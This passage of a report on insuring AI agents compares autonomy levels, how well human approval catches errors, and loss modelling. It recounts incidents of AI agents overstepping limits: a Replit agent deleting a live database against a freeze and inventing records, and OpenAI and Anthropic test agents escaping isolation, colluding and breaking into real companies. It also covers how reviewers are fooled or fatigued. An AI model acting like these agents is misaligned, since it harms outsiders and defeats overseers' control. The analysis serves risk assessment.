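Zhu's terminology partly obscures the difference between authority to act and human supervision. Zhu calls the degree of autonomy a "first-order rating variable", but then compares the same model in a drafting tool and in a payment system. The two uses differ in what the model can do at least as much as in how closely people supervise it.

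### Losses from text alone

Systems that produce only text also show the limits of a single scale. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal fare and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

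In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

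*A Word of Caution*, a note from the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The case is therefore weak evidence about how AI fails, but it is better evidence about liability for the text a chatbot produces, because the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

The chatbot made no bookings and changed no records. In Zhu's classification it would be an assistive system, and Zhu accepts that such systems can lead to liability claims. Answering a customer in the airline's name is better understood as an action, and the chatbot did it without approval, so for that task it was at step 4 or higher. Step 1 covers writing text, but it assumes that someone at the company reads the draft before it has any effect, and no employee read this one. The amount at stake depended on how many customers the chatbot answered.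 If 1,000 customers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have come to C$650,880.

The table's example of a lawyer using ChatGPT comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which ChatGPT's text could cause harm only after people acted on it. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched an answer with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document and filed it in March 2023. According to the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), LoDuca had checked the document for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Schwartz had searched for the full text of one case and failed to find it, but still relied on it.

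The order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. The judge listed several harms, including the other side's wasted time and money and the risk that Mata had lost the benefit of real arguments. Much of the penalty was for the lawyers' later conduct. The judge found bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

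ChatGPT was at step 1 here and, as expected at that step, its error did no harm until a person acted on it. But that person could file documents in a federal court. The potential loss from a draft depends on the authority of whoever uses it, so drafting for a court carries a different risk from drafting for a trainee's private notes, even though both are step 1. Insurance for such a mistake is also uncertain. Leung and colleagues note that several AI liability products advertise cover for invented information, while whether a lawyer's ordinary professional policy would cover it depends on the wording. The finding of bad faith would complicate a claim further.

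Both penalties were small, but text can also cause large losses. Trout and colleagues observe that AI incidents have gone from invented refund policies to lawsuits over wrongful deaths, and they take this as a sign that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

### Full autonomy in a test copy

The opposite case is an agent with complete autonomy and almost no authority. Suppose the company tests its invoice agent at step 5 on a copy of its accounts, with made-up suppliers and no connection to the bank. If the agent paid every forged invoice and deleted every record, the company would restore the copy and start again.

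This depends on the copy being properly isolated. If it contains real customer records and the agent has a working email account, the agent can still leak them. If someone has left a live bank password in the settings, the agent may be able to send real money. OpenAI cautions that the software connecting a model to its tools does not by itself isolate the agent. An insurer would therefore need to know what the test system is connected to.

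### What a single scale keeps and loses

A scale based on the person's role still shows whether anyone had a chance to stop a loss before it happened, which an insurer has to know. The five steps also partly reflect the agent's authority, because it gains the power to send money between steps 2 and 3. But they leave out the amount of money, the chance of getting it back and the number of outsiders affected, which can easily matter more than the difference between two steps.

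Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong, the company never recovers the money, and a clerk who reviews payments catches half of the errors. An agent at step 3 handles 100 payments a month, averaging $200,000 each, and the clerk reviews them all. Its expected monthly loss is 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $10,000. An agent at step 4 makes 1,000 payments a month of $50 each with no review. Its expected monthly loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $50, or $50.

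The agent with less autonomy has an expected loss 200 times as large as the other agent's. The clerk would have to catch more than 99.75% of its errors to bring that loss below the other agent's.

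## How much protection human approval gives

That calculation assumed the clerk caught half of the errors. In recent experiments, reviewers caught between about 14% and 76% of the problems, depending on the task and on what they could see. At 14%, approval makes an agent at step 3 hardly safer than the same agent at step 4.

### Four conditions for a useful approval

Approval reduces losses only if the person sees the relevant facts, understands them, has time to consider them, and can refuse or reverse the action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly says that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work.

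An approval request often leaves out the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows the user prohibited.

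Sometimes the request is complete but hard to understand, or there are too many requests to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

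The power to refuse can also be weaker than it looks. A clerk whose manager counts invoices per hour has a reason not to stop and query one, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists freedom from career penalties among its principles of oversight. Refusal also fails if the software ignores it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An agent is reliably at step 3 only if other software blocks each action until the person approves it.

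### Approval, review by exception and monitoring

The clerk can approve every payment beforehand, as at step 3. Under review by exception, the clerk sees only large or unusual payments, for example when an agent at step 4 refers an invoice above its limit. With after-the-fact monitoring, the clerk reads a log of payments the agent has already made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the roughly equivalent terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop".

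It considers prior approval the strongest of the three but also the slowest, and warns that at high volume people start approving actions without checking them. Review by exception needs a way to tell bad actions from unusual ones. Monitoring works at any volume but finds individual errors late, when the money may already be gone.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces research on these weaknesses to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely and that they show automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence independently. A clerk who has seen the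 invoice agent get 500 payments right has good reason to check the next one less carefully, so human review may become less reliable as the agent improves.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Unlike automation bias, which comes from trust in the machine, approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, so a clerk who distrusts the agent can still approve its 300th payment of the day without checking it carefully.

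### How people supervise agents in practice

Some of the largest data sets come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. (A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.)

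At the time, Claude Code's default setting required approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users come to trust the agent and move from approving actions to monitoring them.

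*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. Interruptions don't necessarily prevent harm either. People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to how often an invoice agent's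 actions would be irreversible, since its main job is to make payments that may not be recoverable.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

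Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, changed one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing a product it was about to make the default, and the testers were not risking their own work, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for people protecting their own files. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

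Auto mode takes people out of most decisions, which moves Claude Code from step 3 to step 4. If Anthropic's results hold in ordinary use, that move reduces risk, so an insurer that automatically charged more for step 4 would be penalising the safer arrangement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What reviewers catch in controlled studies

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people do when they see more of the facts. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to approve or reject 12 requests, half of them malicious.

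| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
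| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them may have helped further, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one forged invoice in several hundred. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

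Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they worked with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the defects (39%).

Participants did some checking beyond what was required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Those who missed a defect were usually confident anyway, giving ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of defects and advanced programmers 57%, though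 those groups had only six and seven people.

Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven actions, spending roughly 8 seconds on each request. Some of the actions they approved were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. But 12 let the assistant read private messages.

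Supervision can also work well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and unhelpful defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Even so, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

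### Does approval mainly move the blame?

A sceptic could say that human approval that catches few errors mainly changes who gets the blame. Suppose a clerk approves 600 payments in a four-hour afternoon, or one every 24 seconds, and one goes to a thief. The log records the clerk as the approver of that payment, so the company can call the loss human error, although nobody could have checked the invoices properly at that speed.

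Dissanayake and colleagues partly support this objection. They conclude that final approval isn't enough to make a person meaningfully responsible, because someone can hold formal responsibility without understanding the work well enough to exercise it. Similarly, Feng and colleagues argue that if an agent at their Level 4 needs only a simple approval to complete a task, it is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that completes the task alone. Approval may still help a company meet a legal duty, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, but meeting that duty doesn't make a loss less likely.

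The usual recommendation is that people review fewer actions more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's similar argument that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

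Selective review can protect much more money than reviewing every payment. Suppose the clerk has ten hours a month for 1,000 payments, which is 36 seconds each, and catches 10% of errors at that pace. Suppose also that the 50 largest payments contain 80% of the money and that errors are equally common in payments of every size. Reviewing only those 50 gives the clerk 12 minutes for each. If the clerk then catches 60% of their errors, selective review protects 48% of the money at risk (0.6 × 0.8), compared with 10% for reviewing everything. It would protect more money even if the catch rate rose only to 13%.

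But people may not use the extra time. Yan gave a second group an automated reviewer that let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 54% of the seven, no better than the people who saw everything. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and received about 11 requests each, but blocked only 40%. Its members mostly chose "ask me" as their rule and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. (Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.)

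Yan's results show that fewer requests won't automatically make people more careful. They don't refute selective review, because 18 requests in a few minutes would hardly tire anyone, and a cut from 18 to 10 is far smaller than one from 1,000 to 50. There is stronger evidence that people review long streams of requests badly than that they review short ones well.

Selective review also depends on choosing the right actions to review. A thief could split one large false invoice into thirty small ones, so a company that reviews only large payments needs a limit on the total the agent can send without review. The request to send the auditor a file also looked routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

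Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### What an insurer would need to see

An insurer needs records and tests to find out how many errors a human approver catches. It can learn almost nothing about this from a company's assurance that a person approves every payment. Asking the clerk is little better, because people were confident about defects they had missed, and Yan's participants reported high levels of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked least.

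| Condition | Evidence an insurer could ask for |
| --- | --- |
| The person sees the relevant facts | Examples of the approval screen, showing whether it includes a recent change to the supplier's bank details |
| The person understands them | The share of deliberately planted errors that the person catches |
| The person has time | The median time per decision, compared with how long a competent check takes, and the length of the queue |
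| The person can refuse or reverse | Records of rejected payments, and timed drills in stopping the agent and recalling money |

Several of these measures come from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes indicators for each condition of effective review. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, which would make automation bias easier to detect.

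Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters, who assess and price risks for the insurer, should ideally obtain override rates, which measure how often people reject or change what the agent proposes. An override rate is useful only alongside the agent's error rate. Suppose the invoice agent gets 20 of 1,000 payments wrong. If the clerk rejects three payments, the clerk has caught at most 15% of the errors. If the clerk rejects 20, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the override rate doesn't show how many of the rejected payments were wrong.

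Planting errors measures the clerk's catch rate more directly. The company could slip 100 false invoices into the queue over a year, with a safeguard that stops any payment on them. If the clerk caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. If the company planted only 20 and the clerk caught 12, the range would be roughly 40% to 80%, which is too wide to support much of a discount.

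The planted invoices should be rare and unannounced. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task separated the two. The second group had only six people, but the comparison suggests that frequent tests could keep the clerk unusually alert and make ordinary review look better than it is.

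Time per decision is easier to collect but also easier to misread. A median of three seconds on twelve-page invoices is good evidence that nobody read them, but a median of two minutes might only mean that the clerk was doing something else. Neither measure covers payments sent in automatic mode, which the clerk never saw.

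## How losses change along the scale

Once an insurer has estimated the clerk's catch rate, it can start to work out what a company would lose at each step. It needs to know how often a wrong payment gets through (frequency), how much each one costs (size), and whether many customers suffer losses at the same time (correlation). Autonomy affects frequency fairly predictably. Its effects on size and correlation are harder to estimate and matter more to whether an insurer can carry the risk.

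### A year of invoices at steps 3, 4 and 5

In a hypothetical example, the invoice agent handles 10,000 payments a year averaging $5,000, or $50 million in all. It gets 0.5% of them wrong, regardless of size, and the company never recovers a wrong payment. That makes 50 wrong payments a year, worth $250,000.

At step 3 the clerk reviews everything and catches 90% of the errors. The five that get through cost the company $25,000. At step 5 nobody checks, so the company loses the full $250,000.

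At step 4 the company lets the smaller half of the payments, averaging $500, go out unchecked, and the clerk reviews the larger half, averaging $9,500. Each half contains 25 errors, worth $12,500 in the unchecked half and $237,500 in the reviewed half. The clerk misses 10% of the $237,500, or $23,750, so the total loss is $36,250.

| Step | Wrong payments that get through (clerk catches 90%) | Average loss | Yearly loss if the clerk catches 90% | Yearly loss if the clerk catches 50% |
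| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| 4 | 27.5 | $1,318 | $36,250 | $131,250 |
| 5 | 50 | $5,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Moving from step 3 to step 4 multiplies the number of losses by 5.5 but raises their total cost by only 45%, because the extra losses are small. An insurer might not notice the change if the policy has a $1,000 deductible for each wrong payment, every unchecked payment is below $1,000, and every reviewed one is above it. The insurer would then expect to pay $21,250 a year at both steps, and $212,500 at step 5.

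The clerk's catch rate affects losses more than the choice between steps 3 and 4. If it falls from 90% to 50%, the loss at step 3 rises by $100,000, about nine times as much as a move to step 4 would add. At 14%, the bottom of the range in recent experiments, the company would lose $215,000 at step 3. Moving to step 4 could make the company lose less than it did at step 3 if the shorter queue let the clerk catch more than about 95% of errors in the large payments.

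Step 2 gives the same result as step 3 if the clerk checks equally carefully, except that no software fault can send money without the clerk. At step 1 the clerk also enters the payments and can make mistakes. If a clerk working this way got 0.2% of payments wrong, the company would lose $100,000 a year, four times the loss at step 3, so losses don't necessarily rise with every step.

### Why a company might accept higher losses

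Reviewing payments costs money. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a general rule in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*: a check is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent is at least as large as its cost.

Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends five minutes on each review, so each review costs $3.33. Reviewing a $500 payment prevents an expected loss of only $2.25 (0.5% × 90% × $500), so it isn't worth doing. Reviewing a $9,500 payment prevents an expected loss of $42.75. Reviews break even at a payment of about $740.

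Adding the clerk's wages to the losses makes step 4 become the cheapest, at $52,917 a year. Step 3 costs $58,333, and step 5 still costs $250,000. A sensible company would choose step 4 over step 3, accepting an extra $11,250 in losses to save $16,667 in wages.

Insurance complicates this choice because the company keeps the savings in wages while the insurer pays most of the losses. With a $1,000 deductible, reviewing a $9,500 payment saves the company only $4.50 on average, barely more than the review costs. With a deductible below about $740, the company would have no direct financial reason to review any payment unless the insurer required it or raised the premium after a loss. This is moral hazard, which can arise without recklessness because the company is doing the same calculation with a smaller share of the loss.

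### When one mistake repeats

The figures so far treat the 50 errors as separate accidents. A repeated mistake is more dangerous than separate accidents, which are fairly easy to plan for, even when there are many, because the yearly total doesn't vary much.

The agent sends 40 payments a day, worth $200,000 in total, over 250 working days. If a thief tricked it into sending every payment to the wrong account, the company at step 5 would lose in a day and a quarter what it normally loses to errors in a year. At step 4, the unchecked payments total $10,000 a day, and the thief would need to get the rest past the clerk.

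Approval at step 3 makes a long run of losses less likely, because a clerk who spots one false account will probably stop the other payments too. It doesn't rule out such a run, because a clerk who believes the new bank details are genuine may approve all the payments.

The size of such a loss depends on how fast the agent can spend money and how long it takes someone to notice. Noticing can take a while because agents often fail silently, as Trout and colleagues point out. An agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results, whereas a conventional program may crash. Autonomy makes this worse because nobody checks the first bad payment before the second goes out.

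Some evidence suggests that well-placed checks reduce the largest losses in particular. Xu and colleagues applied their rule to 1,000 records of coding agents at work, intervening only where the expected saving justified it. The average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%. The records were real, but the researchers estimated the dollar losses using their own rules about what each kind of action might cost, so the 72% is a modeled result and not a measure of what an insurer would save.

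### Failures shared by many companies

An insurer can cope with heavy losses at one company if its other customers' losses are ordinary. It has much more trouble with accumulation risk, where many customers have losses at the same time, for example because of a faulty update to a model they all use.

Xu and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Each year, a shared failure affects every policyholder with probability *q*. The average loss per policy is *m* in an ordinary year and *M* in a shared-failure year. Within either kind of year, policyholders' losses are independent of one another.

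As the insurer sells more policies, the average loss settles close to *m* in an ordinary year and close to *M* in a shared-failure year. What remains is the uncertainty about which kind of year it will be, and more policies do nothing to reduce that. The variance of the average loss per policy tends to

q(1 − q)(M − m)²

Suppose every customer runs the invoice agent at step 4 and loses $36,250 in an ordinary year. A shared failure has a 1% chance of happening, and each customer would then lose $2 million instead. Multiplying the difference of $1,963,750 by the square root of 0.01 × 0.99, about 0.0995, gives a standard deviation of about $195,000 per policy, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million.

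The expected loss of about $55,900 per customer a year makes the risk look more manageable than it is. An insurer with 10,000 customers that collected exactly the expected loss would take in $559 million a year. It would pay about $363 million in 99 years out of 100 and appear very profitable, but it would owe $20 billion in the other year.

Autonomy probably has little effect on *q* but a large effect on *M*. A model update goes wrong just as often whether or not clerks review the payments. But suppose the same failure at step 3 would cost each company only $200,000, because most clerks would notice something odd and stop approving payments. With an ordinary loss of $25,000, the standard deviation would be about $17,400, less than a tenth of what it is at step 4.

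This benefit depends on the clerks' judgements being reasonably independent. Ten thousand clerks are less alike than ten thousand copies of one model, but they would all use the same kind of approval screen. If the faulty model gave a convincing explanation for each wrong payment, many of them might approve it. A firm limit on the agent's total daily spending would cap the loss even if every clerk were fooled.

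### Dependence on a few model providers

A single failure could affect many agents at once because most of them depend on a few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A flaw in a popular business application could have a similar effect. Researchers found one that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

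A model update can cause a shared failure even without a breakdown or an attack. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many people found it sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing users' delusions. In an invoice agent, the same change might make the model too likely to accept a supplier's claim that a bill is overdue, and the problem would affect every company using that model.

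Leung and colleagues explain that a change in a model's behaviour is harder to insure than a hurricane because it has no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. For a hurricane, insurers can relate damage to physical measurements such as wind speed. Leung and colleagues conclude that losses would not be independent, that the largest possible loss has no clear upper limit, and that a premium reflecting that loss would be higher than customers would pay.

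Spreading customers across providers only partly reduces the variation in losses. If the customers in the example were split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation would fall from about $195,000 to about $113,000. The worst year would be much less likely, but the chance of at least one provider failing would roughly triple.

Trout and colleagues note, reassuringly, that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model goes offline, but it is less useful when the model keeps running and makes bad decisions, because nothing triggers the switch. Frequent updates also remove old vulnerabilities quickly, although they can introduce new ones. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across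 many agents, but none had caused a major loss by mid-2026, when Trout and colleagues were writing.

Even a simple outage costs more at higher steps. If the model goes down for a day at step 1, the clerk keeps working without the model's notes. At step 5, payments stop, and the company may no longer employ anyone who knows how to make them.

### Incidents compared with usage

The best available attempt to measure frequency is an index in Trout and colleagues' report that compares AI incidents with AI use, much as road-safety statistics compare deaths with miles driven. The incident measure averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year: press-reported incidents, lawsuits and, separately, OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about matters such as banned accounts and removed content. The usage measure combines the numbers of users and messages, the volume of text processed, and business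 spending.

From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the period. Dropping any one data series still gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. Of the 45 combinations tested with one or two series removed, 44 showed a decline.

Losses can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose the invoice agent's workload grew in line with the index, from 10,000 payments to 45,000 in a year, while its errors doubled from 50 to 100. Its error rate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.22%, but at step 5 the company's expected loss would double to $500,000.

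The index is a weak measure of accidents, as Trout and colleagues admit. It has only three yearly data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. Banned accounts and removed content may represent misuse that a company stopped rather than harm that happened. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, while businesses contribute little to the incident data and have good reasons to keep their mistakes private. The only comparison within one company is also less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only 12%.

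The index also doesn't cover the size of losses, about which Trout and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect some of the wrongful-death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also point to a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that says it lost contracts worth tens of millions because of false statements in Google's AI search results. In experiments they cite, AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

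The worst cases are probably getting worse, but a few striking examples aren't enough to show how quickly. As incidents become more frequent, the largest will tend to set new records even if the typical incident stays the same size. If the number of incidents doubles every year and their severity doesn't change, the largest in a three-year period has a four-in-seven chance of falling in the last year.

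These examples also show little about how action authority affects losses. Google's search feature and the chatbots in the death cases, like Air Canada's chatbot, produced text that nobody reviewed before users read it. They could cause large losses because they reached many people and those people asked about serious matters.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Evidence about agents that take actions comes mostly from individual incidents. Trout and colleagues describe one in which a coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and made up about 4,000 records. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still change the database.

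The break-ins of 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents could run programs and install software packages inside an isolated test environment, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. They had no permission to attack outside companies, and the controls around them were supposed to prevent it.

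The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production server processes, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed access to a limited set of internal datasets and reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to Fortune (2026), Modal Labs, another technology company, said an OpenAI agent had reached it too.

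METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The loss calculation assumed that one error does not make another more likely. But when agents share information, one agent's discovery can lead to hundreds of harmful actions, so the number of agents a company runs may be a poor guide to the number of independent risks it has.

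Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents involving four versions of its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they had permission to break into a fictional target. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet and that their instructions set no limits on where they could look.

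The harm varied by incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model took credentials from a real company whose name matched the fictional target's and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. A third broke into one company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The fourth incident, from January, also involved break-ins at outside organisations.

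On paper, all these test agents were at step 4, acting alone within limits, but the limits failed. OpenAI's agents broke through theirs, and the limits on Anthropic's agents had never been properly in place. An insurer that relied on the written limits would have badly underestimated what could happen.

In the invoice example, the company can lose at most the amount of the mistaken payment, but the agents in the break-ins harmed outsiders, whose losses have no such limit. None of the three companies gave a dollar figure for the damage in these accounts.

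Some of the incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest of Anthropic's first three dated from April, but the company did not find them until late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything. At step 5, people are supposed to be able to monitor and stop the system, but that offers little protection if nobody is watching closely enough to recognise a problem.

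These agents' behaviour is weak evidence about business software, because they were instructed to attack something and lacked the safeguards on released products. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is uncertain even for hacking tests, because the search missed the January incident, and it does not indicate how often an invoice agent would cause harm.

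### Why incident records can't yet settle the question

To show that losses rise with autonomy, researchers would need to compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy, but incident records seldom state the level. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database with fields including the type of system, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the root cause. Their preliminary list has no field for the level of autonomy. They also want to collect logs, and an investigator might be able to work out the level from these if the company kept them.

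Coding the step would also take judgement. The Replit agent could be coded at step 1 based on its instructions, which were to change nothing, or at step 5 based on what it was able to do. A useful record would include both steps and whether a person saw the action before it took effect.

Even a carefully coded list of accidents would not give the accident rate at each step, because nobody publishes the number of uneventful actions. Suppose 80 of 100 incidents involved agents at step 5. If those agents also carried out 80% of all actions, their accident rate would be the same as that of the other agents, but if they carried out only 20%, it would be 16 times as high.

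Data on costs is just as scarce. Xu and colleagues note that there are no histories of settled claims involving AI agents, so they tested their method partly on simulated customers. Leung and colleagues found no published figures on how claims develop for any of the AI insurance products they reviewed. They cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026, but caution that the count shows which problems are common without measuring how often customers claim or how much the claims cost.

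Past losses may also become a poor guide to future ones unusually quickly. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of coding tasks agents can complete without help was doubling roughly every four months. An agent that works alone for longer can do more before anyone checks the results, so a company could stay at step 4 for two years while the amount of work done between checks grew many times over.

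## The argument that cover shrinks as autonomy rises

People who think insurance covers a smaller share of losses as agents gain autonomy argue mostly from policy wording, because claims records can't yet show whether they are right. How far the wording supports them depends on what they mean when they say insurers "respond less".

People who say that cover shrinks as autonomy rises could mean that existing policies fail to pay. For example, the company moves its invoice agent from step 3 to step 5, keeps the same policies, and finds after a loss that none of them applies. They could also mean that insurers refuse the risk, by turning the company away or adding an exclusion at renewal. Or they could mean that insurers accept the risk but charge a higher premium or set a lower limit.

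FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* gives the clearest version of the argument, which concerns existing policies. It reports the view of ACA Group, an adviser to financial firms, that a policy requiring a breach may not pay when an agent deletes records or "authorises an errant payment", because there is no outside attacker and no unauthorised access. The article adds that a policy becomes less likely to pay as a system moves from drafting text to making changes independently. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) repeats the claim.

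Both articles credit the scale to researchers, and FinTech Global places them at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. The source is probably Zhu, who works there and describes such a scale. Zhu argues that autonomy makes claims more frequent and more severe, which is a reason for insurers to charge more, but doesn't argue that policies pay less often at higher levels. Zhu also says that a cyber policy may not cover an AI performance failure without a security breach, but that gap doesn't depend on the level of autonomy. The claim that cover shrinks as autonomy rises therefore seems to be the articles' own inference.

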